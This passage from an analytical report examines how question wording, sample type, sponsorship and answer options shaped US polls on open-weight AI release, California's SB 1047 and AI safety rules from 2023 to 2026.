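| January 2026 | 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts | Keep "powerful AI technology" from enemies and maintain America's strategic advantage | 69% | 21% | 11% |
| June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters nationwide | Same as January 2026 | 71% | 17% | 12% |

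The AI Policy Institute changed the question between polls, which may explain some of this apparently large change in opinion. The new wording, in its *Generic Toplines* (2026), replaces "models" with "technology", a broader word that could include computer chips. It also adds a second benefit, America's strategic advantage, to only one of the two options, though supporters of open models say they want that advantage too. In August 2026, during a policy dispute over open weights, Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that American leadership in AI depends on a strong, open ecosystem.

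The samples also changed. The later ones consist of likely voters, who tend to follow politics more closely and may be less likely to answer "not sure". According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI also gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading. People who click at random tend to spread their answers evenly, so counting them less widens the gap between a popular option and an unpopular one. The published description of the January 2025 poll doesn't mention this adjustment.

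The question's position in the survey may also have affected the answers. It comes second in the published results for January 2025, after a general question about excitement and concern. In the June 2026 results it comes twenty-third, after questions about bioweapons, losing control of AI, and foreign governments obtaining American technology. If AIPI asked the questions in the published order, the June 2026 respondents had been thinking about threats for some time before they reached this one.

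The two surveys with identical wording differ much less. The share choosing to keep AI from enemies was 69 percent in January 2026 and 71 percent in June, a difference well within the margin of error, although the first survey covered only ten districts. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports a margin of about four to one in a February 2026 poll of 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races. Opinion may have shifted during 2025, but AIPI's figures can't separate a shift from the effects of the new wording and samples. The 2023 question about bad actors adds to the doubt, because its result of 65 percent was already more restrictive than that of the January 2025 survey. A chart of all the results would therefore show a fall followed by a rise.

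People who want to keep AI from enemies don't always support policies meant to do so. In January 2026, 69 percent of respondents prioritized this goal, but only 50 percent supported export controls on AI software and hardware after reading arguments for and against them. Twenty-three percent opposed the controls and 27 percent were unsure. The gap was smaller in June, when 64 percent supported the controls. Support for restricting open release might also fall once people heard the objections.

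The "enemies" question also does not mention publication. A foreign government can steal a closed model, and respondents may well have been thinking of theft. In June 2026, AIPI found that 70 percent supported requiring developers to have strong cybersecurity to keep foreign governments from obtaining "proprietary" AI technology. That rule would protect models a developer wants to keep secret, and someone could support it while believing that developers should be free to publish other models.

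Some of AIPI's questions describe rules that would restrict open release without naming it. In June 2026, 71 percent supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release to ensure that bad actors could not weaponize them. A sufficiently capable open-weight model might never pass such a test, because users can remove its safeguards. Of the voters in the ten House districts, 68 percent supported holding companies legally responsible when people use their models to cause serious harm, such as by creating bioweapons, and 15 percent opposed it. The question included the objection that the policy could "unfairly punish developers for misuse by bad actors". AIPI did not ask whether supporters would still favor the policy if it discouraged open release.

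### Distrust of large AI companies

One argument for open release is that it prevents a few companies from controlling AI, and many Americans share the underlying worry. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) reports that SSRS surveyed 1,006 adults from September 8 to 11, 2023, just after AIPI's survey asking about open sourcing. Sixty-eight percent supported a proposal to break up the big AI companies, and 32 percent opposed it. Support was similar among Democrats (71 percent) and Republicans (67 percent).

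The wording probably increased support for a breakup. Before answering, respondents read that supporters thought a breakup would make AI safer, increase competition and create opportunities for small businesses. The only opposing argument they read was big companies' claim that they can provide better services with more control, which many people would discount as self-interested. In another question, respondents read that four companies "dominate" AI, and 75 percent then said big tech companies should not have so much power.

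Vanderbilt's published questions also offer no "not sure" option, so its 68 percent isn't directly comparable with AIPI's 47 percent against open sourcing. Excluding the undecided from AIPI's result gives 67 percent against. This adjustment is rough because undecided people, if pushed to choose, might not split the same way as everyone else. But it suggests that in September 2023 Americans were about as likely to oppose open sourcing as to favor breaking up the companies that would otherwise control the models.

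A person could want to take power away from Google and Microsoft without wanting powerful models released openly. Vanderbilt found that 76 percent wanted to regulate big tech companies as public utilities, which would have to give small businesses equal access at uniform prices. Seventy-three percent supported a publicly run technology hub that would compete with private AI companies. Under either policy, as after a breakup, some organization could still control each model and watch for misuse. But Vanderbilt did not ask about open release, and some of its respondents might have welcomed it as another way to weaken large companies.

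Concern about the companies' power continued after 2023. In a July 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters, 59 percent said AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it (Napolitan News Service, 2025). AIPI's "enemies" question offers these voters little real choice, because the alternative to security is more freedom for AI developers. A question that set security against wider public access to AI, or against less control by big companies, might produce a closer result.

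### What people use

Americans' behavior is more favorable to open models than their answers to AIPI's questions. DeepSeek's chat app became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). Yet in RAND's survey of 2,000 Americans that spring, 72 percent rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or higher out of 10. The people who downloaded the app were not necessarily the ones who were concerned.

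Downloads of DeepSeek's app are weak evidence of support for open release. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, but the app sends users' questions to the company's computers, as an app for a closed model would. People may have downloaded it because they wanted a free chatbot or were curious about one in the news, and many probably didn't know the weights were available.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University asked 500 people about the language models they use. Twenty percent named Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and 72 percent named ChatGPT. Some of those who named Llama had probably encountered it as an assistant inside one of Meta's apps.

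Software developers choose open models more deliberately. Most of the popular open models created in 2025 came from China or were based on Chinese models, and people had built more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to the American Action Forum. But these developers are a small and unusual part of the public, and many of them live outside the United States. The same article cites an estimate that switching from proprietary to open models could cut average prices by more than 70 percent. This might appeal to voters, but none of the polls above mentioned it.

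### Polls since 2025

A search for 2025 and 2026 polls of the public found none with a direct question about open weights, although one may exist. Supporters of open models don't seem to have produced one either. The British firm Public First surveyed businesses for Meta about open-source AI, according to Drummond, but a survey of businesses doesn't measure public opinion.

Polls about Chinese AI have focused on US-China rivalry. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's release, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) told 2,076 registered voters that China's latest models were now on par with American ones. Forty-seven percent saw China's progress as a threat to national security, 30 percent thought China could overtake the US economy, and 23 percent were not concerned. The question did not mention that some of the Chinese models were open. Someone alarmed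 by China's progress could want American companies to publish less, to avoid helping Chinese developers, or to publish more, so that the world doesn't come to depend on Chinese models.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 33 percent were not sure. These beliefs could affect opinions on open release, since publishing American models gives away less if China is already ahead, but Pew's article doesn't report any question about this. A May 2026 YouGov survey for American Compass (2026) found widespread opposition to exporting advanced AI chips, but a government can stop chips at a border, unlike weights that anyone can download.

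At most, these polls show that American voters in 2023 were more likely to oppose than to favor open sourcing models described to them as powerful. Some of them probably had no opinion until AIPI asked. Given the later results on misuse and foreign enemies, many voters would probably still be wary, especially if a pollster mentioned terrorists or China. Those results don't establish that a majority would ban open release, or that people object to publishing less capable models. In a better poll, pollsters would explain that developers cannot recall published weights and that open models reduce dependence on a few companies. They would then ask separately about ordinary models and the most powerful ones, with "not sure" as an option each time.

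## How question wording changed the results: the polls on California's SB 1047

In early August 2024, two pollsters each asked about 1,000 California voters whether they supported SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest AI models. In the first poll, 65 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. In the second, which began four days after the first ended, 28 percent supported it and 46 percent opposed it. Both polls were online, and opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a week, so most of the difference probably comes from what respondents read before they answered. At least eight polls asked about the bill between May and September 2024. Most of the pollsters published their wording, so readers can compare it with the text of the bill.

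### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company that fine-tuned one of these models would also have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

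Most of the bill's duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

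Before training a covered model, the bill would have required a developer to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. These duties extended to copies and modified versions, so a developer that published its weights would have had to consider what other people might do with them. The shutdown duty, however, applied only to copies the developer controlled. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

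California's Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking these rules. If the violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders.

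Reasonable care is the standard of negligence, so a careful developer would not have broken the bill's main rule even if its model contributed to a catastrophe. It could still have broken a more specific rule, such as the duty to hire an auditor. The bill gave victims no new right to sue and left their existing rights unchanged. The misdiagnosed woman in the earlier example could still have sued the chatbot's developer for negligence. SB 1047 would not have applied to her case, because a single misdiagnosis falls far short of a critical harm.

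Legislators amended the bill on August 15, after four of the polls had ended. The earlier version would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. The final version had only a nine-member board to approve certain regulations, such as changes to the computing threshold. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### The polls side by side

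Groups that had co-sponsored the bill paid for two of the polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned the earliest poll, which appears in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action commissioned the only national poll, whose questions are in YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran four polls on SB 1047. It announced the July results in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, and the full questionnaire is in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The American Prospect, a political magazine, reported the late August result. AIPI wrote the September questions with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill.

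The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll from the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the wording and results.

| Dates in 2024 | Sponsor | Sample | What the question said | Support and oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | Companies must test powerful systems and add safeguards. No opposing arguments | 77% support | Not available |
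| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if the developer did not take precautions. Arguments from both sides | 59% to 20% | +39 |
| August 4–5 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, in the press release's summary | 65% to 25% | +40 |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | A new state agency, fines for small startups. Arguments against only | 28% to 46% | −18 |
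| Late August | AIPI | Californians | Same opening sentence as in July | 70% support | Not available |
| September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same description as in May. No opposing arguments | 78% to 12% | +66 |
| September 13–14 | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Safety plans, audits, a state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. Arguments from both sides | 62% to 25% | +37 |

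Support for the bill in AIPI's polls rose from 59 to 65 to 70 percent over the summer. Between the first two polls, opposition also rose and net support barely changed, while the share taking neither side fell from 22 to about 10 percent. Support for individual provisions rose almost uniformly between July and early August, for example from 74 to 83 percent for safety measures and from 70 to 80 percent for liability. The simplest explanation for these increases is that the August survey, for whatever reason, produced fewer undecided answers, rather than that enthusiasm grew. The later figure of 70 percent is harder to judge because The American Prospect does not give the share opposed, and legislators had amended the bill by the end of the month.

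### Inaccurate and selective descriptions

Respondents to the Chamber's poll first read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". This had some basis at the time, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis of the bill's March version, also mentions a new state entity that would oversee development. But overseeing development is a weaker power than deciding how models can be developed.

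Starting with the agency also put the least popular part of the bill first. In AIPI's July poll, 53 percent supported creating the Frontier Model Division, the lowest support for any of the eight provisions in the survey. A pollster can therefore lower support for a bill by choosing which provision to mention, without writing anything false.

The Chamber's respondents next read that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not implement "orders from state bureaucrats". Fines of that size were possible, but mainly for repeat violations or for models that cost well over $100 million to train. A company that can spend that much on one model is not a small startup in the usual sense. According to The American Prospect, the bill's cost threshold was higher than the estimated cost of any model known at the time. In the final text, the fines are for breaking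 duties set out in the bill itself, and the Attorney General would have had to win them in court. The text mentions startups only to say that they and academic researchers should have access to computing power.

The most serious problem may be that Bold Decision's description doesn't mention safety tests or any of the harms the bill was meant to prevent, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Someone who learned about SB 1047 only from this question would have known what it might cost but not why it was proposed. Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill, and pointed to the financial penalties.

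State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the question the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen. Strictly speaking, a push poll is a campaign tactic in which callers pose as pollsters to spread a damaging claim to thousands of voters, and nobody analyzes the answers. The Chamber's poll was not a push poll, because it had an ordinary sample of 1,005 people and the Chamber wanted the results for publicity. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the magazine that the question was "really badly biased", which is a fairer description. The strategist was surprised that it had produced only 46 percent opposition.

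Supporters of the bill also described it selectively, though they stayed closer to its text. The polls for the two co-sponsors told respondents that "California companies" would have to test their most powerful systems and add reasonable safeguards if a system could cause catastrophic harm, and that the Attorney General could hold companies accountable if they failed to do so. But the bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California. The description also left out the annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the size of the penalties, so the bill sounded less demanding than it was.

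Support for SB 1047 was almost the same in two surveys that described the bill in almost the same way, at 77 percent among likely California voters in May and 78 percent among registered voters nationwide in September. Between the two surveys, legislators amended the bill and opponents campaigned against it. The match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if most respondents were reacting to the description and knew little else about the bill. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) presents the two results as consistent, and also cites 75 percent support among Latino voters in a poll by the Latino Community Foundation. But the May and September polls share any bias in their common wording, so their agreement does not show that the description was fair.

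In the May poll, David Binder Research also asked people for their opinion again after telling them more about the bill's main provisions. Support rose from 77 to 82 percent. This shows that the provisions were popular, but it is little evidence of how support would hold up against criticism.

### Arguments for one side, and their order

Bold Decision's poll gave respondents one argument against the bill, that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" might drive companies, investment and jobs out of California, and none in its favor. The two co-sponsors' polls had the opposite imbalance. They included no explicit arguments for the bill, but they described biological weapons and power cuts as examples of what it would prevent, which has much the same effect as an argument in favor.

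AIPI's July question included arguments from both sides. Supporters argued that powerful models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that California had to make sure developers took precautions. Opponents argued that the bill would create red tape, push companies out of the state, and hurt small and open-source developers most. Respondents also read that opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering", which is more an insult than an argument and could make opponents seem unreasonable.

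The results suggest that AIPI did not at first find the most persuasive arguments against the bill. In July, 20 percent of respondents opposed the bill, but only 16 percent said in a separate question that they agreed more with the opponents' arguments. In early August, the figures were 25 and 16 percent, according to AIPI. Some people who opposed the bill evidently did not find their own reasons among the arguments presented. In September, after Ball had helped with the wording, 25 percent opposed the bill and 28 percent agreed more with the opponents' arguments.

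The order of the arguments can also affect answers. People may give more weight to the last argument they read because it is fresh in their minds, or to the first because it shapes how they understand the rest. AIPI put the supporters' arguments first in July and last in September. Support was slightly higher in September, but this is not evidence of an order effect, because AIPI had also changed the description and the arguments. Pollsters usually control for order by showing half of the respondents one order and half the other, but AIPI's published wording gives only one order for each poll.

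Earlier questions can affect answers too. Just before the Chamber's question on SB 1047, respondents read that California had long been a global leader in technology, and that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. Asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, 80 percent said "very" or "somewhat" important. They then read that SB 1047 might drive the industry away, so supporting the bill would have been slightly inconsistent with the answer most of them had just given.

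The Chamber next asked whether state or federal government was better placed to make policy on AI safety. Fifty-one percent said federal and 25 percent said state. Rosenblatt took this to show serious concern about state regulation such as SB 1047. But respondents had just read a hostile description of a state law, and people can prefer national rules without objecting to state ones in the meantime. In the September poll, 47 percent said California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, while 34 percent thought only the federal government should regulate AI. In July, AIPI's respondents preferred California leading on regulation to avoiding "harsh regulations" by 57 to 16 percent. Few people would choose harshness, so the July wording probably helped the supporters of regulation.

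### "Neutral", "not sure" and no third option

The Chamber's respondents could answer "neutral" on SB 1047, and 26 percent did. AIPI and YouGov offered "not sure". A neutral person may have considered the bill and found the arguments evenly balanced, whereas someone who is not sure may not have understood it. Bold Decision offered both answers when it asked whether people had a positive or negative view of AI in general, and 37 percent chose "neutral" while only 4 percent said they did not know or were not sure. The Chamber's question about SB 1047 had no "not sure" option, so the 26 percent who answered "neutral" probably include people of both kinds.

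In YouGov's poll, 78 percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were not sure. YouGov then asked the same people whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, this time without a "not sure" option, and 80 percent said sign and 20 percent said reject. If nobody else changed sides, about four-fifths of the undecided respondents chose rejection, but some supporters may also have doubted that the governor should sign, perhaps because they preferred a national law. Leaving the undecided out of the first result would have given 87 to 13 percent, making the bill look more popular than the forced choice did. Economic Security Project Action put the 80 percent in its headline, although opposition was 8 points higher on that question than on the first.

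AIPI's July survey contains a similar contrast. When asked how their representatives should vote on the bill, 47 percent of respondents said for, 15 percent said against and 38 percent were not sure. Another question asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no option for unsure respondents. Sixty percent chose "just right", 25 percent "not aggressive enough" and 14 percent "too aggressive". Many of those who had no opinion on the vote must have given one here, and the middle answer is the obvious choice for someone who is guessing. The 60 percent is therefore poor evidence that Californians had judged the bill's requirements and found them reasonable.

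Support for the bill also depended on what AIPI asked people to endorse. In the same July sample, 59 percent supported the bill, 52 percent thought Newsom should sign it and 47 percent wanted their representatives to vote for it. Opposition fell as well, from 20 percent to 14 and 15 percent, so the main change was that more people were unsure.

### Whether the question mentioned liability

AIPI's wording from July and late August describes liability more explicitly than any other published description. Respondents read that the bill would "create liability" for developers if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. This is a reasonable summary of a negligence rule, but it omits that the Attorney General could have sued before any harm occurred and that victims could not have sued under the bill. Some respondents may have supported the bill because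 they expected it to compensate victims directly.

AIPI then asked about the bill's provisions one at a time. Seventy percent supported holding developers of large models liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models, 9 percent opposed it and 20 percent were not sure. This wording omits the condition about precautions, so taken literally it describes strict liability. Yet the provision had more support than the bill, whose description included the condition. This does not show that Californians preferred strict liability to negligence, because the question about the bill also included opponents' arguments and the question about the provision did not. Without those arguments, five of the eight provisions had the support of at least two-thirds of the sample.

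In early August, AIPI asked when a developer should face enforcement. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have affected, had proposed that the state hold companies liable only after a catastrophe. Seventeen percent agreed, while 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. The bill's final text fell between these two positions. Its largest penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could have gone to court over other violations too. Respondents were choosing when enforcement should happen, not what standard of care developers should meet, and someone who chose early enforcement could still want victims to be able to sue afterwards.

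The other pollsters told respondents less about liability. The September question mentions "civil actions for violations" by the Attorney General, without explaining that a developer might have to pay damages or that reasonable care would be a defense. In the co-sponsors' polls, the Attorney General could hold companies "accountable", which might mean anything from a public reprimand to a large fine. The Chamber's question mentions fines but no harm that would lead to them. SB 1047 polls are therefore better evidence of whether people wanted safety rules than of who they thought should pay for harm.

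### Writing the question with an opponent

By September, supporters and opponents of the bill could each cite a poll that favored their side. Ball and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, then agreed on a set of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, describes the result as an adversarial collaboration, meaning research that people with opposing views design jointly.

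Their first question described the bill's safety plans, audits, certification of compliance, state board and lawsuits. The description was broadly accurate, although the board in the final text would have had a smaller role than regulating models directly. The question then presented opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. Supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons came next. Respondents favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent, which was close to AIPI's earlier polls and very different from the Chamber's.

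Ball had reason to object to wording that made the bill sound better than it was, and Colson had reason to object to wording that made it sound worse. A hidden bias is therefore less likely than in a question that one side writes alone. The result is also harder to dismiss, because an opponent of SB 1047 who distrusted AIPI could still have trusted Ball to insist on a fair account of the case against the bill.

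The collaborators also asked two further questions, and the bill's lead shrank each time.

| September question | For the bill or its supporters | Against | Neither | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose, after a short argument from each side | 62% | 25% | 13% | +37 |
| Which side's arguments do you agree with, after more arguments | 54% | 28% | 18% | +26 |
| Which side do you agree with, after lists of supporters and critics | 48% | 33% | 19% | +15 |

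The second question added the arguments that AI laws should focus on current harms and that the national government should handle long-term risks. The third added endorsement cues, or information about who supports or opposes a proposal. People often use these cues as a shortcut when they do not know the details. The listed supporters included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large labor union. The listed critics included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, academics, and many AI startups and investors.

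The cues seem to have affected Democrats most. Between the second and third questions, the share siding with the bill's supporters fell from 61 to 50 percent among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans, from 46 to 47 percent. Pelosi and Breed are prominent Democrats, and Musk had endorsed Donald Trump that summer, so their names might well have made a Democrat who knew nothing else about the bill more doubtful. The third question also repeated arguments from both sides, including the burden on smaller companies, so the names may not explain the whole drop.

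The three results don't cleanly measure how people change their minds, because the same respondents answered every question in turn and the wording differed. The first question asked whether they supported the bill, while the others asked which side they agreed with. Someone could support the bill and still find its critics more convincing on a particular point. Even so, the decline suggests that some of the initial support was shallow. A public campaign would have exposed voters to more arguments and more famous names than a single survey question can. The bill led on all three questions, which is some evidence that it would have kept its lead through such a campaign, at least if both sides had received equal exposure.

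Working with Ball did not solve every problem with the poll. He was one critic, and the case he helped write differed from the Chamber's. It focused on open-source AI and concentrated power and left out jobs and companies leaving the state, so a business group might have considered it too mild. The first question was also nearly 150 words long, and respondents who had never heard of the bill had to form an opinion after reading it once. They may have been poorly prepared to answer, even if both sides considered the question fair.

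The collaboration also did not control how people used the results afterwards. AIPI wrote in its headline that "2.5x" more voters supported the bill than opposed it, which was the ratio for the first question; for the third, it was less than 1.5. Astral Codex Ten likewise quotes only the 62 to 25 percent result.

### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them. They may want to be polite, assume that the pollster would not propose something unreasonable, or find agreeing easier than thinking of an objection. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. Pollsters can detect it by showing half of a sample a statement, such as "AI developers should pay for harm their models cause", and the other half its opposite. If most people in both halves agree, the answers are at least partly due to the format. Pollsters can reduce the bias by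 describing two positions and asking which one respondents prefer.

AIPI's national poll of likely voters in June 2026 used both agree/disagree and two-sided questions. In the three agree/disagree questions, 82 to 86 percent agreed and 6 to 8 percent disagreed. For example, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". In the two-sided questions, the leading option usually got between 55 and 71 percent, with exceptions at 47, 73 and 78 percent.

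| Statement in June 2026 | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems, and Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% | 9% |

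Agreement bias probably explains some of the gap, but the questions also differ in content. An off switch sounds like common sense and has no downside for the respondent, whereas the two-sided questions often mention slower innovation or more government control. The statement about Congress combines two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should deal with it, so a person who accepts only one cannot answer accurately.

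The two most similar questions concerned policies that would make developers prove something before building more powerful AI. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should show they could control systems smarter than humans before building them. Sixty-three percent of the same people preferred the temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation. But the ban would make it illegal to build any system more powerful than today's, including ones far less capable than a human. A voter could sensibly support the first policy and reject the ban, so the 19-point difference doesn't measure agreement bias.

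The 2024 polls give another reason for caution. In early August 2024, AIPI asked Californians whether they supported the emergency shutdown requirement in SB 1047, rather than whether they agreed with a statement, and 82 percent supported it. That is close to the 86 percent for an off switch in 2026. Both questions presented an attractive safety measure without any argument against it, which may matter more than the words "agree" and "disagree".

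Questions that present both sides can produce similar results even when their wording differs. In June 2026, AIPI asked five questions that each contrasted a stronger government role in checking advanced models with a weaker one.

| Question in June 2026 | Stronger role | Weaker role | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
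| Safety review or a focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The range is only 7 points, even though the questions used different arguments and alternatives. Respondents answered the questions in sequence and may have wanted to seem consistent, so answers from five separate samples might have varied more. Still, the results suggest that wording has less influence when a pollster describes both options in reasonable terms. The large differences between polls on SB 1047 came mainly from descriptions that left out one side.

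A randomized experiment could measure these effects separately. The pollster would randomly split one sample in half, give each half a different version of a question, and compare the answers. With 500 people in each half, a gap of more than about 6 points would be hard to attribute to chance, so it would point to the wording. None of the pollsters who asked about SB 1047 reported such a test. Hou and colleagues randomly assigned participants in their experiment on human-like language, but they varied the articles that participants read rather than the wording of a policy question.

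A pollster could have shown half of a sample the Chamber's description of SB 1047 and the other half AIPI's, keeping the earlier questions and answer options the same. Support differed by 37 points between the two separate August polls, so an experiment of this size would easily have shown whether the descriptions caused the gap. It would have been too small to detect a shift of two or three points from reversing the order of the arguments.

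## Who answers the polls, who pays for them and how much respondents know

Many of the results on liability and open release come from opt-in panels, whose members signed up to take online surveys. Advocacy groups paid for most of these polls, and many respondents had probably never considered the subject. Some opt-in respondents answer carelessly or dishonestly, but they are unlikely to have produced the large majorities described above. It is harder to judge how many people in those majorities had a firm opinion.

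### How opt-in panels work

Panel companies recruit members through ads on social media and search engines, and through websites that offer rewards for taking surveys. Members can take as many surveys as they like, for a small payment each time. One company recommended paying respondents at least $8 an hour, or about 67 cents for a five-minute survey. A pollster can hire a single panel or use a marketplace such as Cint, which sells access to many. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to fellow pollsters, Langer (2026) complained that marketplaces list hundreds of panels without explaining how each one recruits.

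People who join these panels differ from the rest of the country, so pollsters weight their answers. If women are half of the population but only 40 percent of a sample, the pollster counts each woman as 1.25 people and each man as about 0.83. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) used panels supplied by Cint for its June 2026 poll and weighted the answers by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting can't correct for differences that a pollster doesn't measure. For example, people who take online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

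Pollsters also use attention checks, and some add questions to catch people who are lying. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Maryland questionnaire, respondents have to pick the word that does not belong among three days of the week and "April". They also have to say what they did in the past week, and the options include winning an Olympic gold medal. The university's pollsters disqualify people who fail.

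*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer 2026) is the most relevant test of these checks because its 11,114 respondents came from a Cint marketplace. Eighteen percent claimed to have done at least one thing almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station or using Fizzypress, a social network that Pew Research Center invented. Seven percent answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. Removing everyone who failed the trap questions cut that share to 1 percent and reduced the average advantage an answer gained from being listed first from 7 points to 3.

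Other checks work less well. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* found that most bogus respondents passed the common tests for attention and speed. Some campaign pollsters keep only respondents they can find in a database of registered voters. In Mercer's test, this raised the average order effect to 9 points because many honest people would not give their names and addresses. AI programs that take surveys are a newer problem. Langer cites a 2026 study of several panels that found signs of them in 6 to about 20 percent of responses, and in 41 percent on one panel.

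Careless answers distort small percentages most. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of respondents under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3 percent of young Americans agreed when Pew asked a random sample, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*. If 7 percent of a sample say yes to everything, a belief held by 3 percent of the others will appear to have about 10 percent support, while one held by 80 percent of the others will appear to have about 81 percent.

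Random clicking can also shrink a large lead, such as the one in AIPI's June 2026 poll, where 78 percent chose safety mandates, 8 percent chose leaving responsibility with users and 14 percent were not sure. If 18 percent of the sample clicked at random among the three answers, a true split of 88, 2 and 10 percent would produce nearly the same figures. The effect was probably smaller, because AIPI gave less weight to people who failed its checks and because careless respondents tend to pick the first option. Still, careless respondents can't easily turn a minority view into one with a 70-point lead.

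### How probability samples differ

Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Pew, for example, selects households from the US Postal Service's list of home addresses and invites people by mail to join a panel that takes surveys online. People can decline the invitation but can't join without one, so someone looking for easy rewards has little chance of getting in.

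In 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three probability-based samples, a test described in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Researchers compared the answers with reliable figures, mostly from the government, on 28 subjects such as health, work and voting. The opt-in samples were wrong by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability-based samples by 2.6. Each sample had about 5,000 people, which gives a usual margin of error of about 1.4 points, so most of the opt-in error came from something other than chance.

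Probability panels are biased too, because they overrepresent people who take part in politics. All three panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the correct figure. Enns and Marshall argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (2026) that random selection is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey. There is no official figure for how many Americans want AI companies to be liable, so nobody can say whether an opt-in poll on that question is off by 1 point or 6.

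### What the margin of error covers

AIPI's June 2026 poll had 1,007 respondents and a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin would be about 3.1 points at the 95 percent confidence level (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,007)). The 0.5 assumes evenly split opinion, which gives the largest margin.

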